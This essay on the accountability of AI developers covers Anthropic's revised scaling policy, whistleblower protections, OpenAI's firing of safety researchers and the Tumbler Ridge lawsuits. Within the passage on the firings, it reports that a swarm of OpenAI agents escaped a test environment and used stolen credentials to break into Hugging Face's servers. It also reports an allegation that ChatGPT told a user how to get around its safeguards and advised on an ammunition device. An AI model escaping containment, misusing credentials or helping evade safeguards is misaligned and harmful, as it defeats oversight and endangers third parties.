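- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

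The first promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so if it is four months ahead, it has promised a delay of about four months at most. The second applies only when everyone else is already being careful. Both promises therefore apply when a pause would hurt Anthropic least. In the case that most worries people, a close race between several companies whose models aren't safe, Anthropic has promised to explain its reasoning, get approval from the board and the Trust, and "strongly consider" pausing.

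The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement on 18 November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, in The Next Web, the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped commitment. The Center counted more than a thousand signatures within a week. The signatories included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and presumably didn't sign in hope of a pause. Their common ground with the safety researchers who signed may be the charge that Anthropic is hypocritical.

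Hypocrisy would be a fault in Anthropic, but it wouldn't make the argument for the rewrite wrong. That argument is the company's version of "someone else would do it", and it has the same weakness. It holds only if Anthropic is safer than the companies that would overtake it, stays safer under the same commercial pressure that made the pause look too damaging, and is right that a pause wouldn't lead others to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run while it improved its safeguards. This is a little evidence that a company in the race can withstand a short pause, but Anthropic's worry is about long ones.

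Anthropic's reasoning is open to a moral objection even if all its factual claims are correct. Suppose a pharmacist sells a dangerous pill with a warning label because she knows that, if she stopped, the shop across the road would sell it without one. Fewer people may die because she stays in business, but a customer poisoned by her pill still has a complaint against her, and "you would probably have bought it over there" is a poor reply. Anthropic's reasoning will persuade someone who thinks a developer's duty is to keep total harm as low as possible, but someone who thinks its first duty is not to endanger people itself will ask why other companies' recklessness should change that duty.

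Every developer can also use this argument at the same time. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it rigorously confirms this, judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Google counts the weaker protections on other public models as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Suppose one careless company releases a model that can help attack power stations. Three careful companies then relax their safeguards slightly, and each correctly judges that its own change adds hardly any risk. Together, the three changes may add considerable risk, and no framework makes any one company responsible for the total.

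### Can a company owe what it can rewrite?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy looks more like an announcement of plans than a promise to the public. When Pelham promises a hospital to report security faults within a day, only the hospital can release it from the promise. But Anthropic's own board can release Anthropic from any part of the policy, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change and the board consults the Trust. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and a "living document", and put five versions into effect between February and July 2026.

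Inside the company, the policy works like a law, which imposes duties until a legislature repeals it. Staff can hold Anthropic to whatever version is in force, and Anthropic must publish each change by the day it takes effect. But people whom a model might hurt can't vote out Anthropic's directors for weakening the policy, as voters can vote out legislators who repeal a good law. The Trust comes closest to representing those people, and it has no veto over changes to the policy.

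California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the document a developer uses to comply with the law may not be the one people argue about. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI covers it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Google has kept to a single document. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, though OpenAI also judges what is acceptable.

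A company can also fall short by failing to update its policy. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way by August 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, still under the 2025 framework. Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new practices. Yet that summer it had paused training, isolated its research computers more strictly and extended its monitoring. OpenAI's conduct had improved even though its document was out of date, and a company with an excellent document could equally behave badly.

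This suggests treating the duty as separate from the policy. If a developer has a duty not to expose people to serious danger, it had that duty before it wrote a policy and will still have it after the next revision. The policy is the company's plan for fulfilling the duty, and a revision can make that plan better or worse. Anthropic's critics therefore need to show that its new plan fulfils the duty less well, whether or not the company broke a promise, and this brings back the argument about the pharmacist.

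The promise still mattered because it gave staff a fixed standard. Under the old policy, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could argue that Anthropic was obliged to stop. Under the new one, the two executives comply if they read the Risk Report, consider the objections and conclude that the benefits justify the risk, even if their judgement is poor. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only compliance with procedure, not the quality of the outcome.

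### Objecting from the inside

If Pelham's evaluator worked at OpenAI and thought a model was being released too early, she could ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. She could also report a suspected breach of OpenAI's framework, which the company promises to investigate. At Anthropic, she could report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report. If it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the possible recipients is a board member. The board gets a quarterly account of all such reports, including those the company found baseless, and Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them.

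Employees can only object to what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share the complete Risk Report with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive. That is reasonable, but an employee who would have noticed a problem in the complete report may now see only the redacted version.

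If the channels for raising objections fail, an employee can refuse to take part in the release. California forbids employers to retaliate against someone for refusing to do something that would break the law. This protection doesn't cover refusing to work on a release that is dangerous but legal.

An employee who resigns can criticise the company only if her contract allows it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to disparage it, although he expected to lose his shares in the company as a result. After press reports about these agreements, OpenAI released former staff from them. Anthropic now promises that any non-disparagement clause will leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. But former staff normally still have to keep the company's secrets, which often include the facts that would convince an outsider.

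### What the law protects

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, in force since January 2026, is narrower than its reputation. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. At Pelham that means the evaluator and probably not the product lead, who might be the first to see that customers will get untested tools. A developer may not punish such an employee, or use a contract to silence her, if she has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

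1. The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. That means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.
2. The developer has broken SB 53 itself.

To be protected by the law, she must also make her disclosure to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators are not covered.

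An attack on a single hospital could easily fall below the threshold for a catastrophe. The evaluator would then have to rely on the second ground, for example by reporting that Pelham had not followed the framework it published under SB 53. If Pelham has promised in that framework to test every model with its tools, the law protects her when she reports a missing test, but Pelham can reduce what she can safely report by removing the promise.

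The law is stronger on procedure. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report suspected illegality to the government or a superior, but not those who report dangers that break no law.

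Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. The act would fill several of these gaps nationwide. The Senate bill went to committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises developers of the most powerful models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025.

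| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Employees and contractors, present and former | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed laws |
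| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases |

Of the three, only Europe protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use this protection against an American employer. The American bill's advantage is that an engineer could report a serious danger without having to find a law the company had broken.

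### The firings at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had revealed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

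ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI wrote that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him any more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

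Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive information because they thought safety required it, in which case OpenAI fired them both for breaking the rule and for trying to make AI safer. It would help to know whether OpenAI would have fired someone equally careless with information unrelated to safety. In a case under SB 53, the employer has to prove the answer to much the same question. But SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR or other AI companies, so a case brought by a researcher in Korbak's position might never reach that question.

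OpenAI has more than commercial reasons to want confidentiality. An exact description of how its agents broke into Hugging Face would help anyone who wanted to repeat the break-in. Companies will also be less willing to let outside investigators in if they can't control what information the investigators receive. A safety researcher who carelessly shares such details can endanger the public he means to protect.

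In the researchers' favor, OpenAI had chosen METR as its investigator. Telling an investigator something relevant does much less damage to an employer than telling a newspaper, and an investigator who hears only what the company has approved can't do the job properly. The engineers' code puts warning an appropriate authority ahead of secrecy when lives are in danger, but METR has no official authority, and neither side has said the researchers faced such an emergency. Their case would be strong if METR needed what Korbak told it, and much weaker if he went well beyond the investigation or ignored a clear instruction. OpenAI hasn't said what the information was, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

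If OpenAI owes the public an honest investigation when its models break into other people's computers, it can fulfil that duty only through employees who answer the investigator's questions. An employee who does so carries out the company's duty as well as his own, if he stays within his role. Korbak thinks he stayed within his, and OpenAI disagrees. The three researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissal had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That fear is plausible even if OpenAI was right to fire them, because a colleague who doesn't know what they did wrong can't tell what she is still allowed to say to METR.

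## When safety staff and leadership disagree: the Tumbler Ridge case

Unlike OpenAI's dispute with its three researchers about what staff may tell an outside investigator, the lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are about what the company itself should have told the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's reviewers wanted to report a ChatGPT user months before she killed eight people, and that its leaders overruled them. OpenAI disputes important parts of this account, and no court has decided whether it is true.

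### From the flagged account to the apology

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. One of the lawsuits gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI deactivated the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

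On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a staff member before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI went to the police after the attack and said it had considered alerting them in 2025. In a letter of 26 February to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not alerted the police in 2025 because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would report the same account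 if it found it today.

That spring, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

An apology and a better rule don't amount to admitting blame, as Collins's gin example showed. OpenAI could say that it regrets a decision that was reasonable given what it knew. But that defence works only if the old threshold was reasonable and OpenAI applied it properly.

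### Who made the decision?

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

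In the September complaints, the plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One teacher's complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone under him and alleges that Altman ratified it. Her lawyers make this allegation "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but don't claim to know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

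Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or oversaw the investigators. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral or who had the final say.

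Kwon could be right about Lehane even if someone else overruled the investigators. The two sides may also be describing the same review in different words. The plaintiffs allege a "credible" threat, while OpenAI's threshold required planning that was credible and imminent. During the review, eight months before the attack, an investigator could have found the threat credible and urged calling the police, and a manager could have replied that nothing suggested an attack soon.

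British Columbia's own lawsuit depends less on Lehane. The province announced in July that it had hired lawyers to sue over OpenAI's "failure to notify law enforcement" (Government of British Columbia, 2026) and filed the case in San Francisco on 21 September. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that "management" refused. If the province wins, the money will go to the community, with some of it for a new school.

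Suppose the investigators did recommend a referral and were overruled. They would then have done most of what Collins's membership duty requires, by using their roles to try to get OpenAI to protect the public. One of them could still have called the RCMP alone. The engineers' code would support that call if the investigator thought lives were in danger. But the caller would have been passing on a stranger's private conversations against the employer's decision, and could have been wrong about her. SB 53 would have been little help, because it was not yet in force and the casualties at Tumbler Ridge were below its threshold for a catastrophe.

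### A therapist, his superior and a threat

California's courts have dealt before with people who heard of a planned killing at work and did not warn the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976, Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued over her killing by Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley. The court was deciding only whether the parents had grounds to sue, so it assumed their allegations were true.

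In August 1969 Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana. Moore and two colleagues agreed that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. The police detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her.

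Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that nobody try to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

Under the common law, people normally have no duty to control another person's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The exception is for someone who has a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that a therapist's relationship with a patient is enough. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have done so by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

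The campus police had also heard about the threat, and had taken Poddar into custody. But the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tatiana, and therefore no duty to warn her. This part of the decision helps OpenAI, because under it, knowing about a danger doesn't by itself create a duty to warn.

### Why the university could be liable

The court allowed the parents to sue Moore, Powelson, the two colleagues and the Regents, who govern the university, "as their employer". It described a therapist's duty, measured by the skill of an ordinary member of that profession, but no separate duty that the university owed Tatiana. The natural reading is that the university's liability was vicarious and its duty derivative, meaning that it could be liable only for its employees' failures.

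Some authorities the Supreme Court of California relied on put a duty on an organisation. The court cited a rule that a hospital must take reasonable care to control patients who may endanger others, and a federal case in which the Veterans Administration sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's past. The patient borrowed a car and killed his wife, and the Veterans Administration was liable for her death. A plaintiff could use these examples to argue that a company itself can owe a duty to protect others, but they don't show that a company can breach that duty when everyone who works for it has been careful.

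The parents had also complained that the therapists didn't get Poddar confined. Holding Moore liable for that would have meant blaming him for failing to overcome the decision of his superior, Powelson. The judges called this "a rather onerous duty" and left open whether the law should impose it, since a statute protected Moore from the confinement claim anyway. But they let the parents pursue Moore for failing to warn. He therefore faced the same claim as Powelson, even though he had tried to have Poddar confined and Powelson had countermanded him.

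The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs sue OpenAI and Altman, and they treat the reviewers as having been right. If they followed *Tarasoff* exactly, they would have to argue that the reviewers owed the victims protection and failed to give it, and that OpenAI must pay as their employer. That argument would be awkward because, on the plaintiffs' own account, the reviewers wanted to call the police. The plaintiffs would also struggle to show a special relationship between the reviewers and Van Rootselaar, who was nobody's patient at OpenAI and had probably never heard of the people who read her messages. Any relationship she had there was with the company.

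### Failure to warn the police

To win a negligence claim, plaintiffs generally have to show a duty, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused. Nobody disputes the harm at Tumbler Ridge.

The argument for a duty is that OpenAI gave Van Rootselaar an account, could read what she wrote, and could ban her. ChatGPT also answered her individually, in conversations that could be as intimate as some therapy. But OpenAI never agreed to treat her, and it knows its hundreds of millions of users much less well than a psychologist knows a patient. A company may reasonably argue that if custody of Poddar didn't give the campus police a special relationship with him, a user account doesn't create one either.

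In another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument that it couldn't have known would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the conversations and considered calling the police.

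The special relationship matters only if the complaint is that OpenAI failed to protect people from somebody else, because everyone already has a duty not to endanger others by their own conduct. In autumn 2026, Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards and had advised her on improving an ammunition device. If that is true, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's product made her more dangerous, which is a different wrong from staying silent. The families' claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting is closer to this argument.

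To prove breach, the plaintiffs then have to show that a reasonably careful company would have called the police. *Tarasoff* holds therapists to the standards of their profession, but people who review chatbot conversations have no comparable profession, so a court would have to work out much of the standard itself. The plaintiffs could challenge the imminence threshold in OpenAI's old rule. In *Tarasoff*, Poddar spoke of killing Tatiana after the summer, and the duty covered any "serious danger of violence". OpenAI's rule therefore seems to have been narrower than the duty California puts on therapists, though OpenAI had less information than a therapist, who can ask a patient what he means.

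The province alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". To prove causation, a plaintiff usually has to show that the call probably would have prevented it, which is a stronger claim. In *Tarasoff*, the police did get a call, but they spoke to Poddar and released him. The RCMP would have needed grounds in the summer of 2025 to take a step that still made a difference the following February, such as keeping guns away from her or getting her into treatment. Whether they would have done so depends on Canadian law and on what the police and doctors already knew.

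### Negligent undertaking

A person with no duty to help may acquire one by starting to help. A passer-by can normally walk past a stranger who has collapsed, but he may be liable for making matters worse if he waves away an ambulance, puts the man in his car and then leaves him in a car park. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that California's courts have followed on this point, extends the rule to protect third parties. The rule might cover OpenAI's monitoring. The province alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and claimed to protect minors and the public, but that these protections were "inadequate and unenforced".

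The claim has five elements:

1. *The defendant undertook a service for someone else.* OpenAI looked for users who might be planning violence and considered whether to report them. It could reply that it was enforcing its own rules, not providing the public with a service.
2. *It should have recognised that the service was needed to protect others.* This element looks fairly easy. OpenAI sent the account to reviewers partly to decide on a police referral, which has no purpose except to protect people.
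3. *It performed the service carelessly.* The plaintiffs could criticise the threshold, the decision on this account, or the system that missed her second account.
4. *The carelessness caused physical harm.* The doubts about what the RCMP would have done apply here too.
5. *The carelessness increased the risk, or the defendant had taken over a duty that somebody else owed the victims, or someone was relying on the defendant.*

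The fifth element looks like the hardest to meet. Failing to reduce a danger isn't the same as increasing it, and if OpenAI had never monitored anyone, Van Rootselaar would have kept her first account and the police would still have heard nothing. The RCMP hadn't handed over any of its duties to OpenAI. Reliance is more promising, since a police force or a parent might have taken fewer precautions because they believed OpenAI would report a serious threat, but the plaintiffs would need to show that someone did. OpenAI's blog post saying that it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" won't help them, because it appeared in April 2026, after the attack.

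The rule can also discourage monitoring, because a developer that never looks at its users' conversations hasn't undertaken anything that it could do carelessly. If courts applied the rule too generously, a company's lawyers would be safest recommending less monitoring. The fifth element limits this problem, because it usually protects a company whose efforts merely fell short.

### Whose duty would it be?

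The table applies the four tests of independence to the university's position in *Tarasoff* and to the two claims against OpenAI, assuming a court accepts that OpenAI had the duty in question.

| Test | University in *Tarasoff* | OpenAI: failure to warn | OpenAI: negligent undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Fails. The therapists owed the duty | Passes. The user dealt with OpenAI | Passes. OpenAI took on the task |
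| Content | Fails. The university owed nothing extra | Unclear. Whoever could approve a referral may have owed the same | Passes if the task included work that was nobody's job |
| Breach | Fails. A therapist had to be careless | Fails on the plaintiffs' account, might pass on OpenAI's | Might pass, if the fault was in the system |
| Enforcement | Fails. The parents had to prove a therapist's failure | Probably passes. The refusal could be unreasonable whoever made it | Probably passes, for the same reason |

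For the question of breach, whether OpenAI has a duty of its own matters more if OpenAI's account is right, even though that account is kinder to its leaders. On the plaintiffs' account, the reviewers recommended a referral and somebody senior refused. At least one person then acted wrongly, and OpenAI's failure could simply be that person's. On OpenAI's account, the case is much more like Pelham's. Careful people applied a threshold that seemed sensible and followed the result, and eight people died. But if the threshold was reasonable, the company may not have breached a duty either, which was the collectivists' difficulty with Pelham.

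O'Leary's letter suggests one way OpenAI might have failed without an obvious culprit. On 26 February 2026 she wrote that the company had started working with experts on its criteria "several months ago". If OpenAI adopted the new criteria before the attack, someone could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned under the old ones, and Van Rootselaar's account would have met them. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. It may have been impractical, or the change may have come too late. But if the check was feasible and nobody had the job of doing it, OpenAI never applied its new criteria to conversations it already had, much as Pelham never compared its two files.

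Altman had no relationship with Van Rootselaar except through OpenAI, so any duty he had to protect people from her seems to derive from OpenAI's duty, as the Pelham manager's duty to write to the hospital derived from Pelham's. The allegation that he ratified the refusal connects him to this particular decision, but it is one of the allegations with the least public evidence. Florida also named him as a defendant when it sued OpenAI in June over the company's safety claims.

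### The privacy case against compulsory reporting

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. O'Leary defended OpenAI's discretion, saying the company has to protect the privacy of the great majority of users, who do nothing wrong.

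Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a million, or 100 people, is planning an attack. An automated system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. If the company had to report everyone the system flagged, fewer than one report in a hundred would be about a real attacker. The rest would be about novelists, people joking or fantasizing about violence, and people in distress, and armed police would go to some of their homes.

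Justice William Clark made a similar argument in his dissent in *Tarasoff*. Many patients make threats and few carry them out, he wrote, and therapists who fear lawsuits will protect themselves when in doubt. He predicted that potentially violent people would then avoid treatment or hide what they were thinking, causing a net increase in violence. Chatbot users could react the same way, and it is easier to switch to an unmonitored model than to find another psychiatrist.

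The majority answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save, and that therapists should still reveal no more than they have to. That is easier to accept for a therapist with a few dozen patients than for a system with 10,000 false alarms. But the families aren't asking OpenAI to report every automated flag. People had reviewed and banned the account by the time OpenAI decided not to call the police. If human reviewers in the example dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept every real case, the police would receive about 190 reports, 90 of them about real attackers. Real reviewers won't be that accurate, but privacy is a much better argument against reporting automated flags than against reporting what careful reviewers consider a serious danger.

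Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed only with the result in *Tarasoff*, would have limited the duty to therapists who actually predict violence. He thought that holding them liable for what they should have predicted led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". A similar rule for AI companies would require a report whenever reviewers concluded that a user was dangerous, but wouldn't require anyone to search private conversations. It would protect privacy well, but a company could escape it by employing fewer reviewers or telling them not to write down their conclusions. A legislature that chose this rule would also have to require a minimum amount of review, which would take away some of the privacy protection.

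OpenAI has also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US federal law that restricts companies' disclosure of their users' messages. Even where the act applies, it lets a company tell the authorities when an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. This urgency requirement may be one reason companies favor the word "imminent" in their policies.

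### The cases so far

OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) describes a motion in which the company argued that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are all in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel them to testify. Further motions followed in September. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based there.

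The province evidently disagrees, since it chose to sue in California itself. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, explained that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report Van Rootselaar. Both sides have a point, because the evidence about what the RCMP would have done is in Canada, while the evidence about who decided what at OpenAI is mostly in San Francisco. A judge who sees the case as being about a company's own decision has more reason to keep it in California.

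The choice of court could affect the result, because *Tarasoff* doesn't bind a court in British Columbia. Even in California, OpenAI can argue that Canadian law governs a shooting in Canada. Writing before the province filed its case, Lee calls its legal theory new and the obstacles real in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*.

On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on the narrower question of whether the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT should stay secret. OpenAI and Altman had earlier refused to give them to the province, and had asked her to seal them. Corley found that they had not given specific, compelling reasons for sealing them, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the conversations to be released on 8 December with some narrow redactions, except for those about weapons and explosives.

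Her ruling doesn't settle where the cases should be heard or whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. But she described ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue, which suggests that the cases won't only be about the telephone call that OpenAI didn't make. The conversations should help outsiders judge how alarming the account looked in June 2025. Only OpenAI's internal records and its staff's testimony can establish whether the investigators asked for a referral or who refused it.

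## How the law decides what a company did and knew

To decide what a company did or knew, a court needs an attribution rule, which is a legal rule that determines whose acts, knowledge or intentions count as the company's. The court would need such a rule even if it had a complete record of who said what inside OpenAI. Attribution rules differ between areas of law, so the same facts can make a company liable under one rule and not under another.

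Suppose Pelham is about to release its next model, and three employees each know one fact about it:

- An evaluator knows that the model can break into a hospital's network, but only after thousands of failed attempts. This looks harmless because a person would have to copy out every command by hand.
- The product lead knows that customers will get a tool with which the model can run thousands of commands an hour. Plenty of safe models have one.
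- An engineer knows that the filter for dangerous requests checks what customers type, but not what the model sends to its tools. This doesn't matter for a model with no dangerous abilities, and as far as he knows this is one.

Together, these facts mean that the model can attack a hospital with nothing to stop it. Each employee has recorded their fact in the proper place and has no reason to ask about the other two. Pelham releases the model, and it shuts down a hospital's computers.

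### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability is the rule that makes a company's liability depend most on its employee's. The employer must pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus across the road to block a rival's, and the company had to pay although it had ordered its drivers in writing not to do this. But the employee must have committed the wrong in the course of doing the job. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable for an auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

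American federal courts apply much the same rule to crimes. In *New York Central v United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that one of its managers had paid. A company can now be guilty of a federal crime if any employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

None of the three employees at Pelham did anything wrong, so there is no fault to attribute to Pelham. The hospital's lawyers would have to persuade the court that one of the employees, or someone above them, should have asked more questions.

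### One person's mind as the company's mind

For crimes that require a guilty mind, English courts traditionally considered only the people who direct the company. The leading case on this "identification" rule is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packets and charged a customer the full price because the manager hadn't checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was the fault of "another person" and Tesco itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords acquitted Tesco, holding that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person". Lord Reid explained that when somebody who directs the company acts, "his mind is the mind of the company".

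This rule defeated the prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise, and it favours large companies. A builder who runs his own small firm counts as its directing mind and is likely to be on site when something goes wrong, whereas the directors of a company with hundreds of shops will hardly ever be in the shop where it happens.

Britain has since widened the group of people whose crimes count as the company's. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of an economic crime such as fraud if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every kind of offence. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it, so job titles don't matter much. Having good procedures is not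 a defence for the company.

Pelham's product lead might well be a senior manager under this definition. That wouldn't help a prosecutor, because one senior manager has to commit the whole offence, and he knew only a third of what made the model dangerous. The result would be the same if all three employees were senior managers.

Courts sometimes count a different person's knowledge as the company's when the usual rule would defeat a statute's purpose. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers had secretly bought a large stake in a New Zealand company. The law required their employer to disclose the stake as soon as it knew of it, but its board knew nothing. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, treated the senior investment manager's knowledge as the employer's, since otherwise a company could avoid disclosure by keeping its board ignorant.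 What a company knows in law therefore depends partly on the purpose of the statute being applied.

A 2007 act gave Britain a separate rule for corporate manslaughter. A company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and grossly breaches a duty of care, and if senior management's part in this is a substantial element of the breach. The jury may consider attitudes and accepted practices in the company that encouraged the failure. If patients had died in the attack, prosecutors could therefore have based their case on how Pelham organised its releases without proving any one executive guilty of manslaughter, though they would still have had to trace a substantial part of the failure to senior management.

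### Adding up what employees know

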